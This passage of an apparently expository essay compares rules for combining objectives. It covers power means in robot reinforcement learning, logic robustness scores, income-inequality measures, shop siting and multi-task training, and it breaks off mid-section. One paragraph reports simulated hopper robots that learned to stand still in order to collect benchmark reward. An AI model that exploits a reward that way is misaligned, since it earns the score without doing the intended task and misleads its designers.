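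In *Fulfillment Priority Logic* (FPL), the designer combines objectives in a formula with "and", "or" and "not". Each objective has a fulfilment between 0 and 1. "A and B" is the power mean of the two fulfilments, with exponent p at or below 0. "Not A" is 1 minus the fulfilment of A, and "A or B" is the negation of "not A and not B".

A toy model shows how "and" differs from a sum. Two objectives compete, so effort on one reduces the fulfilment of the other. If the efforts are b₁ and b₂, each between 0 and 1, the fulfilments under the strongest competition are b₁(1 − b₂) and b₂(1 − b₁). The sum is highest when all the effort goes to one objective, which gives fulfilments of (1, 0). The geometric mean (p = 0) is highest when both efforts are one half, which gives (0.25, 0.25) and halves the total fulfilment. El Mabsout and colleagues observe that the sum here behaves like "or", even though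 designers use it to mean "and".

An *offset* lets one objective wait for another. With a positive offset δ, the formula replaces a fulfilment f by

(f + δ) / (1 + δ)

This raises low values and leaves 1 unchanged, so the objective looks less urgent than it is. (The printed formula also allows negative offsets, but these can push a fulfilment above 1.)

For the moon lander, the offset δ is 0 for being near the pad, 0.1 each for being very near, having the legs on the ground and having landed, and 0.5 for saving fuel. With the geometric mean, an objective's weight is proportional to 1/(f + δ), where f is its value. Being near the pad counts six times as much as saving fuel when both are at 0.1, and about 1.6 times as much when both are at 0.9. Fuel therefore gains influence gradually as the landing improves.

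Grouping also changes the objectives' priorities, because a power mean of power means isn't the power mean of the whole list. The geometric mean of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.50. If the last two form a group, the result is 0.40, because the first objective now has half the weight instead of a third. In the hopper's formula, grouping gives the speed objectives as a whole the same weight as the effort objectives as a whole.

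### Why the rule applies to long-run values

FPL doesn't combine the objectives at each step. Like the MORE agents, the robot learns a separate long-run estimate for each one and combines only the estimates. If an objective's fulfilment at step t is rₜ and the discount factor is γ, its long-run fulfilment is

(1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The discounted sum can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ brings it back to the range from 0 to 1.

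Suppose a robot can work or recharge, but not both at once. If it alternates, its fulfilments are (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1) at the next. The geometric mean is then 0 at every step, so a robot rewarded step by step would prefer a policy that always gives (0.2, 0.2). With γ at 0.99, the long-run fulfilments from alternating are both about 0.5, and so is their geometric mean. Combining long-run values therefore lets the robot neglect one objective for a while in order to serve both.

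These estimates count only future reward. An objective that is rewarded once and can't be rewarded again has a long-run value of zero from then on, even though the robot has achieved it. A designer who wants the robot to deliver a package, for example, would have to keep rewarding it after the delivery, or the objective would count as unmet in the formula.

### What a high score guarantees

A high power mean puts a lower limit on every objective. To find it, suppose that n objectives have a power mean of y. One of them can be lowest when all the others are perfect, because they then compensate for it as much as possible. With n − 1 objectives at 1 and the last at f, the definition gives

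yᵖ = (n − 1 + fᵖ) / n

and solving for f gives the minimum fulfilment:

f = (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

El Mabsout and colleagues illustrate this with two objectives, p = −2 and a score of 0.9, and state that each objective must be at least 0.38. The correct minimum is 1/√(2 × (0.9⁻² − 1) + 1) = 1/√1.469, or about 0.83. The printed figure is the minimum for a score of 0.5, which gives 1/√7.

The table gives the guaranteed minimum for other cases. At p = 0, it is yⁿ.

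| Rule | 2 objectives, score 0.9 | 2 objectives, score 0.5 | 5 objectives, score 0.9 | 5 objectives, score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p = 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| p = −1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| p = −2 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Lowest fulfilment | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With two objectives and an overall score of 0.9, even the average guarantees that each objective scores at least 0.80, so a stricter p adds little. The choice of p matters more when the overall score is low or there are many objectives.

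El Mabsout and colleagues recommend the bound for safety-critical uses, but it is weaker than it looks because it applies to long-run averages. With γ at 0.99, a robot that fails an objective completely for 18 steps and meets it perfectly from then on has a long-run fulfilment of 0.83. The bound also applies to fulfilments after any offset is added, so in the case with a score of 0.5 and p = −2, the guarantee of 0.38 shrinks to about 0.07 for an objective with an offset of 0.5.

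### An objective stuck at zero

If any objective is zero, a power mean with p ≤ 0 is also zero, and improving the other objectives doesn't change it. El Mabsout and colleagues treat this as part of what "and" means.

For p between 0 and 1, a range FPL excludes, the power mean still depends on the other objectives when one is zero. With two objectives, one at zero and the other at f, the power mean is f · 2^(−1/p). This is f/4 at p = 0.5 but only f/1,024 at p = 0.1, so the influence of the nonzero objective shrinks quickly as p approaches zero.

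An offset on the stuck objective restores that influence. With an offset of 0.1, a fulfilment of zero enters the formula as 0.091. The table shows how the score changes when the other objective rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Rule | No offset | Offset of 0.1 on the stuck objective |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| p = 0 | 0 to 0 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
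| p = −1 | 0 to 0 | 0.125 to 0.163 |
| p = −2 | 0 to 0 | 0.117 to 0.128 |
| Lowest fulfilment | 0 to 0 | 0.091 to 0.091 |

The offset helps less under stricter rules. A fulfilment close to zero causes almost the same problem as a fulfilment of exactly zero. If the stuck objective is at 0.01 with no offset, the same improvement in the other objective adds 0.045 to the geometric mean and 0.0007 to the harmonic mean (p = −1).

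The problem is worse when several objectives are at zero, because improving just one of them leaves the overall score at zero. Without offsets, an untrained moon lander would get no credit for approaching the pad, because it has never landed or touched the ground with its legs. With the published offsets, the geometric mean and the maximum fuel score, raising nearness from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the overall score from 0.17 to 0.23. Nearness has no offset, so a lander that couldn't get near the pad would get no credit for saving fuel.

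Adding an offset to one objective preserves the influence of the others but also lowers that objective's priority. A designer who wants only the first effect can give every objective the same offset. Objectives at the same level then keep equal weights, but the rule moves closer to the plain average.

### Learning speed and final performance

El Mabsout and colleagues built FPL into a learning algorithm called Balanced Policy Gradient. They compared it with DDPG, the older algorithm it extends, and with CrossQ, a newer one designed to learn from few trials. Each algorithm had to reach a target on the benchmark's own reward, which differs from the formula that Balanced Policy Gradient maximizes. The table shows how many steps each needed.

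| Task | Balanced Policy Gradient | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

The researchers also trained the hopper without FPL. After 48,000 steps, ten runs with FPL averaged a benchmark reward of 2,289, and ten without it averaged 750. The benchmark gives 1 point for every step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Many robots trained without FPL learned to stand still, which scores about 1,000. The FPL formula gives standing still a score of 0.000038, because it requires every limb to move forward.

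In this comparison, FPL replaces the sum with a power mean, but the designer also supplies new objectives, such as a separate speed for each limb. Averaging the same new objectives would show how much the power mean contributes. It probably contributes something, because a robot that stood still with no effort would get half the maximum score from an average of the speed and effort groups, but zero from their geometric mean.

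El Mabsout and colleagues report that their algorithm learns quickly but reaches lower final rewards than competing algorithms. They used p = 0 or p = −1 throughout, and found that the choice affected learning speed more than the resulting behaviour.

FPL is also sensitive to overestimated values, a common problem in reinforcement learning. If every action's estimate is too high by the same amount, a sum still ranks the actions in the same order. A power mean may not, because the error changes how much weight each objective gets. In a hopper test that deliberately weakened one of the usual stabilizing techniques, the average error reached 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true fulfilments are 0.1 and 0.5 and the first is overestimated by 0.627, the geometric mean gives the first objective only about 0.7 times the weight of the second, instead of five times.

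The remedy was to train the estimates partly on the returns the robot had actually received, which tend to be low because they come from earlier, noisier versions of its behaviour. This reduced the error to 0.146 but added another parameter for the designer to set.

### Shadow-lifting

Another line of robotics research has studied when improving one objective should raise the total score. It uses *signal temporal logic*, a language for specifying tasks with time limits, such as visiting two places every four seconds. Each trajectory gets a score, its *robustness*, which is positive if the robot meets the specification and negative if it doesn't. The standard score uses the minimum for "and" and "always", and the maximum for "eventually".

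Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call it *shadowing* when partial progress leaves the minimum unchanged. They require a good "and" to be *shadow-lifting*, meaning that wherever all the terms are equal and not zero, a small increase in any one of them raises the score.

This condition covers only ties. FPL's power means satisfy it, since each of n equal positive fulfilments has a weight of 1/n, but when one objective is at zero, the others have no effect. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, which requires every term to have a positive weight at all finite values. Log-sum-exp meets it, although a term far from the worst can have a weight too small to matter in practice.

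Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that a shadow-lifting rule can't be both *idempotent*, meaning that combining a value with itself returns the same value, and *associative*, meaning that grouping doesn't affect the result. If a rule had both properties, the lists (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1) would each reduce to (1, 1.1) and score the same, although the second is better. Power means are idempotent but not associative, whereas log-sum-exp is associative but combines two equal terms into their common value shifted by the temperature times ln 2.

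The rule that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed is idempotent, shadow-lifting and scale-invariant, and the sign of its score always shows whether the robot has met the specification. But like the softmax-weighted average, it can give a lower score when a term improves. They show that this must sometimes happen with any rule that has their full list of properties. With the setting from their experiments and one term fixed at −1, raising the other from −1 to −0.6 lifts the score from −1 to −0.924, but raising it further to 1 lowers the score to −0.998.

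Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, use the geometric mean of the terms as the score when every term is positive. Otherwise the score is minus a power mean of the violations, with satisfied terms counted as zero. For drives, the second case is equivalent to capping each surplus at the setpoint and then taking a power mean of the deficits, so a stuck deficit doesn't stop the others from counting. However, satisfied terms have no weight until every violation is gone.

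Their demonstration involves an unreachable target, although it concerns "eventually" instead of "and". A vehicle had to pass through a circle at one of nine waypoints. The second waypoint on the initial route was closest to the circle, but the vehicle could not reach the circle by then without breaking the speed limit. A sharp approximation of the maximum gave nearly all the weight to this waypoint and never found a valid route. The mean-based rule also moved the other waypoints, and one of them reached the circle.

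Only the sign of this score is reliable, not its size. If a robot clears one obstacle by 0.01 and another by 1, the geometric mean is 0.1, so a planner that requires a score of 0.1 could accept a clearance of 0.01. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) seeks a score that never exceeds the true minimum and in which violations keep their weight however many other terms there are. Under log-sum-exp, violations lose weight as other terms are added. At temperature 1, a deficit of 3 has 21 per cent of the weight among ten deficits of 2, and 2.6 per cent among a hundred. In a simulation using a version of log-sum-exp adjusted to stay below the minimum, the violations' share of the weight fell from 22 to 4 per cent when a robot arm's task grew from 10 to 80 seconds.

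Damera and colleagues' rule, based on the *sparsemax* function, gives exactly zero weight to terms beyond a threshold distance from the worst. In the same test, the violations kept all the weight. The zeros also save computation. In *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), the same researchers planned movements for two arms up to 27 times faster than with log-sum-exp. But beyond the threshold the rule is worst-first again. This suits a planner that must satisfy every constraint, whereas an agent with one need it cannot meet would ignore its much milder needs.

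| Rule | Do other terms count when the worst is stuck? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | No | Shadow-lifting |
| Power mean of fulfilments, p ≤ 0 | Yes, unless the worst is at zero | Associativity |
| Log-sum-exp | Yes, but sometimes very little | Idempotence |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | Yes, but improving them can lower the score | Associativity, steady increase |
| Uzun and colleagues | Only those that are also violated | Associativity, a reliable margin |
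| Sparsemax | Only those close to the worst | Associativity, idempotence |

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compared seven differentiable logics and found that none has every desirable property. Using a computer proof checker also led them to fill gaps in earlier proofs of shadow-lifting.

Experimental support for shadow-lifting is mixed. Varnai and Dimarogonas compared their rule with the minimum by training a simulated robot to visit two regions repeatedly, with 25 runs for each rule at each level of guidance. When their rule succeeded, it met the specification 20 to 25 per cent sooner than the minimum. With even weak guidance towards the right route, both rules succeeded in every run. Without guidance, the minimum found a feasible route in 84 per cent of runs and their rule in 60 per cent. In the other runs,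 the robot settled on a route that its motors couldn't follow.

Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep the same answer when an image changes slightly, then used a verification program to try to prove that they did. With log-sum-exp, the program succeeded for 46 per cent of the handwritten digits tested. Of the three other shadow-lifting logics compared, including Varnai and Dimarogonas's, one reached 10 per cent and two reached zero, as did the logics without shadow-lifting, so shadow-lifting can't by itself explain log-sum-exp's result.

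## Deprivation across people: the Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak measures

The power mean used to score a robot's objectives is also a standard tool for judging how evenly a population shares its income. The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced it for that purpose in 1970. In a tribute to him, Aaberge et al. (2017) write that his paper radically changed how economists think about measuring inequality. They add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, which Atkinson discovered only after a journal had accepted his paper.

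### An equal income that would be just as good

Atkinson looked for the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good overall as the actual incomes. Economists call this the *equally distributed equivalent*. For incomes x₁ to xₙ and a parameter ε of at least 0, it is

equivalent income = ((x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n)^(1/(1−ε))

This is the power mean with p = 1 − ε, and at ε = 1 it becomes the geometric mean. Atkinson's index of inequality is the fraction by which it falls short of the average income:

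index = 1 − equivalent income / average income

If two people have incomes of 10 and 40, the average is 25. At ε = 1 the equivalent income is 20 and the index is 0.2, so the two would be as well off overall if 20 per cent less total income were shared equally between them. At ε = 2 the equivalent income is 16 and the index is 0.36.

The parameter also determines how much of a transfer from rich to poor can be lost before the transfer stops being worthwhile. Economists call this the leaky-bucket test. Suppose a government takes 10 from the richer person, leaving 30, and only part of it reaches the poorer one. At ε = 0.5, at least 6.1 must arrive for the transfer to be worthwhile. At ε = 2, 0.9 is enough, because 1/10.9 + 1/30 approximately equals 1/10 + 1/40. For a very small transfer, the share that has to arrive is (10/40)^ε, which is a half at ε = 0.5 and a sixteenth at ε = 2.

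*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes ε as the inequality aversion of whoever is judging, by analogy with a gambler's aversion to risk. Sheriff and Maguire write in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* (2020) that experiments on income have found values around 0.25, and that the US Census Bureau often reports results for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The only study they know of that estimated ε for an environmental benefit, a hypothetical clean-up, found a median of 2.8.

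The value of ε can determine whether a reform counts as fair. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) starts with eight incomes between 5 and 1,000, then cuts the lowest from 5 to 4 and raises the next from 10 to 15. Measured inequality falls if ε is below about 1.6 and rises if it is higher. Creedy recommends testing a range of values, since testing only one or two could miss the reversal.

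### Ratios or differences

Atkinson's index is *scale invariant*, meaning that it doesn't change if everyone's income doubles. An alternative is *translation invariance*, under which inequality doesn't change if everyone receives the same extra amount. The Kolm–Pollak measure has this property. For a positive parameter κ, its equivalent income is

equivalent income = −(1/κ) · ln((exp(−κx₁) + … + exp(−κxₙ)) / n)

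and its index is the average income minus the equivalent income, in units of money instead of as a fraction. The table compares the two measures, with ε = 1 and κ = 0.05.

| Incomes | Average | Atkinson equivalent | Atkinson index | Kolm–Pollak equivalent | Kolm–Pollak index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 40) | 25 | 20 | 20% | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| (20, 80) | 50 | 40 | 20% | 32.9 | 17.1 |
| (110, 140) | 125 | 124.1 | 0.7% | 119.8 | 5.2 |

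If the government again takes 10 from the richer person in the first pair, about 3.3 must reach the poorer person under Atkinson's measure and 3.1 under Kolm–Pollak. If both people are 100 richer, the amount rises to 8.5 under Atkinson's measure but stays at 3.1 under Kolm–Pollak.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proved in 1978 and 1980 that these invariances nearly determine the formula. Sheriff and Maguire lay out the argument in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (2013) and again in their 2020 paper. They consider a continuous score that treats everyone alike, rises when anyone gains, and never rises when a poorer person gives money to a richer one. The score is also separable, meaning that the ranking of outcomes for one group doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing. If doubling all incomes must double the equivalent income, the score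 has to be a power mean with p no higher than 1. If adding an amount to every income must add the same amount to the equivalent income, it has to be the Kolm–Pollak exponential. Only the plain average belongs to both families.

Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, identified the measures that lie between these two. He considered every consistent rule under which multiplying all incomes by one number and adding another leaves inequality unchanged. Such a rule must either add an equal amount to every income or scale incomes around a fixed point. In Atkinson's measure that point is zero. If it is −10 instead, incomes of 10 and 40 lie 20 and 50 above it. Doubling these gaps gives incomes of 30 and 90, so the ratio falls from 4 to 3 while the difference grows from 30 to 60. The matching score is a power mean taken after adding 10 to every income. A robot designer who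 adds the same offset to every objective is using this kind of score too, probably without thinking of it as a view about inequality.

Ebert cites several questionnaire studies that found no general agreement on which invariance is right. Some respondents judged inequality by ratios, some by differences and some by a mixture of the two. Some respondents' answers also depended on whether the incomes were high or low.

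### Why deficits are awkward for Atkinson's measure

Atkinson designed his formula for something people want more of. Suppose a planner applies it to distances to the nearest shop. The geometric mean of (1, 9) is 3 and that of (5, 5) is 5, so a planner who wants a low score would choose the unequal pair. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* explains that the formula, when applied to a harm, gives the most weight to the people who suffer least.

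One fix is to make ε negative. This raises the exponent 1 − ε above 1 and gives the familiar power mean of deficits. Sheriff and Maguire derive this version in both papers.

The other repair is to turn each distance into a benefit by subtracting it from a ceiling, but the ranking can then depend on the ceiling. For example, with a ceiling of 10, distances of (1, 9) become benefits with a geometric mean of 3, and distances of (6, 6) become benefits with a geometric mean of 4, so (6, 6) ranks higher. With a ceiling of 20, the geometric means are about 14.5 and 14, so (1, 9) ranks higher.

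| Ceiling | (1, 9) becomes | Geometric mean | (6, 6) becomes | Geometric mean | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (9, 1) | 3 | (4, 4) | 4 | (6, 6) |
| 20 | (19, 11) | 14.5 | (14, 14) | 14 | (1, 9) |

The ranking switches at a ceiling of 13.5, even though the residents' journeys stay the same. Raising the ceiling adds the same amount to every benefit, which moves the geometric mean towards the plain average. (1, 9) has the higher average benefit because its total distance is shorter.

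The Kolm–Pollak measure, like the log-sum-exp soft-minimum, gives the same ranking whatever the ceiling. At κ = 0.1, the deficits (1, 9) score 4.22 and (6, 6) score 4 with a ceiling of 10, and 14.22 and 14 with a ceiling of 20. The ranking still depends on κ, since (6, 6) scores higher once κ is above about 0.13. But κ is chosen to reflect how much inequality should count, while the ceiling is often arbitrary.

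Even when a harm has a natural ceiling, Atkinson's index can be close to zero although risks differ widely. A probability of death can't exceed 1, so its natural complement is the probability of survival. Sheriff and Maguire (2020) studied the risk of fatal cancer from formaldehyde in wood products. Across the US population, the average risk was 1.2 in a million and the highest was 16.3 in a million. The corresponding survival probabilities differ by about 0.0015 per cent, so Atkinson's index would be close to zero. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes* likens this to measuring inequality among billionaires whose wealth differs by a few dollars.

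Cox concluded in *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (2012) that using these indexes for health risks was misguided. He objected partly to scale invariance. Risks of death of 0.001 and 0.0002 have the same ratio as risks of 1 and 0.2, so a scale-invariant index rates the two pairs as equally unequal, although one person in the second pair is certain to die. Sheriff and Maguire accept some of his criticisms but think a better formula can meet them. They prove that Kolm–Pollak has the *mirror property*, meaning that it gives the same ranking whether it is applied to a harm or to the complementary benefit, and that Atkinson's measure lacks it. They concede that there is little evidence about which measure is closer to people's actual preferences, so the case for Kolm–Pollak rests mainly on this consistency between rankings.

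In their formaldehyde study, the choice hardly mattered. A proposed emissions standard lowered the average risk from 1.22 to 1.18 in a million, and a stricter one lowered it to 1.08. The Kolm–Pollak score, which adds a penalty for inequality, fell from 1.35 to 1.29 under the proposed standard and to 1.14 under the stricter one. Each step towards a stricter standard helped every income and ethnic group in the study, and the ranking was the same at all three parameter values they tried.

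### Where to put a shop

Rules disagree when helping one person means moving something away from another, as happens when a planner chooses a site. For distances, the Kolm–Pollak score is

score = (1/k) · ln((exp(kd₁) + … + exp(kdₙ)) / n)

with k positive. It is the same function as mellowmax, with 1/k as the temperature.

Suppose 60 people live at one end of a straight road and 39 live in a village 6 km along it. A planner can put one shop anywhere on the road. The table shows the shop's best position, in kilometres from the larger settlement, first for these 99 residents and then with one more in a farmhouse further along. The exponential rule uses k = 0.2 per kilometre.

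| Farmhouse | Average distance | Exponential | Summed 4th powers | Farthest resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3 |
| At 20 km | 0 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 10 |
| At 30 km | 0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 15 |
| At 40 km | 0 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 20 |

Minimizing the average trip keeps the shop at the larger settlement however far away the farmhouse is. The farthest-resident rule moves it halfway to the farmhouse, past both settlements. If the farmhouse is 20 km away, this cuts the farmhouse occupant's trip from 20 km to 10 km but raises the average trip from 2.5 km to 7.7 km. Under the exponential rule, the occupant travels 17.2 km and the average trip is 3.1 km.

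An exponential rule that treats ordinary differences sensibly can still let a single extreme case dominate the result. If the shop is at the larger settlement, a farmhouse 20 km away counts as much as 55 people living next door to the shop, and one 40 km away counts as much as 2,981. Fourth powers respond more steadily, because a distant resident's weight grows with a power of the distance.

It also matters whether moving the shop would help the extra resident. If they lived on an island 20 km by ferry from every possible site, their distance would be fixed, like the warmth deficit that no action could change. That distance wouldn't affect the choice of site under the average or the exponential rule, but under the farthest-resident rule the planner could put the shop 20 km away from 60 people without worsening the score.

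In *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) tested the exponential rule on supermarkets in the 500 largest US cities. They kept existing supermarkets open and chose sites for 1, 5 or 10 more. They also tried a rule that weights the average walking distance by 0.9 and the longest by 0.1. The table compares the sites chosen by each rule with those that minimize the average, for the 348 cities where the team could solve every version on a laptop.

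| New shops | Exponential: average walk | Exponential: longest walk | Mixture: average walk | Mixture: longest walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 m | −319 m | +27 m | −723 m |
| 5 | +5 m | −376 m | +33 m | −1,188 m |
| 10 | +3 m | −429 m | +27 m | −1,226 m |

The exponential rule greatly shortened the worst-off resident's walk while hardly lengthening the average walk. The mixture shortened the worst-off resident's walk further but lengthened the average more. With a smaller weight on the longest walk, it might have matched the exponential rule's results. Choosing sites only for the farthest resident made the average walk much longer.

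A better argument against the mixture is that it ignores how the burden is shared among everyone except the worst-off person. Horton and colleagues compare distances of (0, 80, 100) and (40, 40, 100). Both have an average of 60 and a maximum of 100, so any mixture of the two gives them equal scores. At k = 0.01 the exponential scores are 68.4 and 64.2, so the more even list ranks better.

The researchers also found a way to solve very large problems by having a computer calculate in advance the exponential of the distance from every city block to every possible site. The task is then to minimize an ordinary sum, as it is with average distance. Choosing sites for five new shops in New York, a problem with 249 million yes-or-no variables, took 122.5 minutes with the exponential rule, 122.4 with the average and 231.6 with the farthest-resident rule. A computer could calculate fourth powers in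 advance in the same way, so this advantage isn't unique to the exponential.

The team's six fairness criteria, taken from a 2021 paper by Logan and others, also single out the exponential less clearly than the team suggests. They require a measure to treat everyone alike, not depend on population size, respond to the overall level as well as the spread, improve when a better-off person takes over some of a worse-off person's burden, satisfy the mirror property and be separable. A power mean of distances with p above 1 meets all of these except the mirror property. A planner who always measures distance, and never converts it to a benefit, has little reason to care about the mirror property.

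### Setting k from the data

To choose k, Horton and colleagues start from an inequality aversion between 0.5 and 2 and multiply it by the sum of the distances divided by the sum of their squares. This makes the choice independent of units, but it can rank options wrongly if someone recalculates k for each one. Take 99 residents who live 1 km from a shop and one who lives 20 km away. With an aversion of 1, k is 0.238 and the score is 3.73. If the remote resident moves to 50 km away, k falls to 0.057 and the score improves to 3.53, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. With k held at 0.238, the score worsens to 30.7.

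Sheriff and Maguire therefore advise setting the parameter k once for all the options under comparison. Horton and colleagues estimate it from the present distances and hold it fixed while the computer searches for sites. The estimate can be poor. When they relocated polling stations in five cities, they aimed for an aversion of 2 but got values from 0.55 to 1.56. Resetting k from the new distances and solving again brought the aversion within about 0.02 of the target and changed the score by less than 1 per cent.

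The score is in metres, so a planner can express other considerations in metres too. In Gwinnett County, Georgia, the team chose 20 early-voting sites and wanted to avoid churches and fire stations. The best plan without a penalty used eight such sites and scored 3,197 m. Adding a penalty of about 41 m for each reduced the number to two and raised the score to 3,263 m.

A score in metres is also easy to misread as the furthest anyone lives from a shop. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) calculated how many more supermarkets cities would need to become walkable, in *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States*. Miami scored 1,040 m and would need 12 more supermarkets to reach 800 m, roughly a 10-minute walk, and more than 100 to reach 400 m. A quarter of the 500 cities could reach 1,200 m with five or fewer new supermarkets. These targets apply to the score, so some residents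 would still live further away. If three people live beside a shop and a fourth lives 400 m away, the score is only 143 m at an aversion of 1.

### From people to drives

The equally distributed equivalent works for drives as it does for people. At p = 4, an agent with deficits of (8, 4, 2) is as badly off as one with a deficit of 6.18 in every drive.

The reasons for protecting the worst-off person don't carry over so easily to drives. The farmhouse's occupant can object to a plan that leaves them 20 km from a shop, even if it saves everyone else more walking in total, because the villagers' shorter trips don't compensate them. But when one agent is both hungry and cold, it bears both deficits, and each matters only through its effect on the agent or on the purpose the agent serves. If ten units of curiosity did an animal more good than one unit of food, choosing curiosity would not be unfair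 to anyone.

Sheriff and Maguire justify their measures with a single person's preferences, but their argument does not carry over to an agent with several deficits. They imagine someone who knows how a harm is spread across a population but not which member she will be. If she dislikes risk, she prefers a more even spread, because she will end up with only one of the outcomes and doesn't know which. An agent has all its deficits at once, so aversion to risk gives it no reason to even out known deficits. A designer needs a different reason, such as evidence that the last few units of a shortage do far more damage than the first few.

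Two of the assumptions behind the formulas are also weaker for drives. The first is equal treatment, which is a moral principle for people but not for drives. People's distances to a shop are also already in the same units, whereas a designer has to put drives on a common scale first. The second is separability, which is doubtful because bodily needs affect one another. For example, eating dry food reduces an animal's hunger but increases its thirst.

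The difference matters most when no available option can meet a need. An agent that gives up on curiosity to stay alive may have no reason to regret it. But a planner who stops counting the farmhouse because no site would help still owes its occupant something, perhaps a delivery service, which no rule for choosing the site can provide.

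## Training a model on several losses when one cannot be reduced

The rules for siting a shop also apply when engineers train one machine-learning model to do several tasks. Each task's deficit is its *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on that task. Training adjusts the model to lower some combination of the losses. If the data for one task contain errors or randomness that no model can predict, its loss may hardly fall, like the warmth deficit in the worked example.

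### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization

Researchers in optimization call an aggregation rule a *scalarization*. The Tchebycheff scalarization is a worst-first rule with weights. The designer gives each loss fᵢ a weight λᵢ and an ideal value zᵢ, and the score is the largest of the weighted shortfalls λᵢ(fᵢ − zᵢ). Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replaced the maximum with log-sum-exp:

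score = μ · ln(exp(λ₁(f₁ − z₁)/μ) + … + exp(λₘ(fₘ − zₘ)/μ))

Here m is the number of losses and μ is the temperature. Each ideal value lies just below the lowest loss the model could reach on that task if the other tasks didn't matter. The model can usually come close to any one of these values, but not to all of them at once.

Because the score is a log-sum-exp, it exceeds the largest weighted shortfall by at most μ · ln m, where m is the number of tasks. With three tasks and μ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.11.

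Accepting this small error reduces the number of training steps. The hard maximum has a kink wherever two losses tie, and near a kink training switches back and forth between them. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, getting within ε of the best score takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with the hard maximum and 1/ε with the smooth version. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes a hundred times as many steps with the hard maximum, but only ten times as many with the smooth version. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so the theoretical guarantees for them are much weaker. If training settles, it settles at a point where no small change improves every loss.

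The smooth rule can also select compromises that no weighted sum can select, like those on Frommann's test curve. If three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), with ideal values of zero, the smooth rule with equal weights selects the third once μ is below about 0.61. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no loss can fall without another rising. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions and with a small enough μ, every Pareto optimal outcome is the best one under the smooth rule for some choice of weights.

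Their experiments compared several rules on three sets of tasks. The table gives the average percentage change in performance relative to training a separate model for each task.

| Rule | Indoor scenes (3 tasks) | Office objects (3 tasks) | Molecules (11 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | +0.88 | −0.61 | −146.3 |
| Geometric mean | +5.15 | −1.63 | −81.2 |
| Largest weighted shortfall | −5.67 | −0.71 | −252.2 |
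| Log-sum-exp | +8.54 | +1.48 | −58.1 |

The hard maximum did worse than the plain sum on all three, and smoothing it gave the best result in each column. The geometric mean did well on indoor scenes, probably because multiplying one loss by a constant doesn't change how it ranks models, and the three tasks there measure quite different things. It did well even though a power mean of harms with p below 1 favours uneven outcomes. A more elaborate method that adjusts the training direction of each task did slightly better than log-sum-exp on indoor scenes (+8.91) and about equally well on molecules, where it took 4.6 times as long.

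The temperature μ still matters. On a rocket-injector design problem, Lin and colleagues measured how far each rule's trade-offs fell short of the best possible set. The shortfall was 0.0273 with the hard maximum, 0.0195 with μ at 0.01 and 0.0324 with μ at 1. No single value of μ was best on all five engineering problems they tried.

Later researchers have applied the rule to other kinds of training. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that in reinforcement learning, the rule avoids settling on a policy that could still improve on one objective without getting worse on any other, as the hard maximum can. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses the smooth form to train language models on several rewards because it was more stable and worked better than the hard form.

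These versions set the ideal at different points. *DPRM* (2026), which scores generated scientific samples on several properties, measures each shortfall from a perfect score of 1. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) scales each objective to run from 0 to 1 and sets the ideal above 1, where nothing can reach it. Moving the ideal can change rankings only if the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and μ = 0.1, moving it from 1 to 2 multiplies the exchange rate in favour of the first objective by about 55.

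### Tilting towards or away from the worst examples

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, use almost the same formula, but with a parameter t that can be negative:

score = (1/t) · ln((exp(tf₁) + … + exp(tfₙ)) / n)

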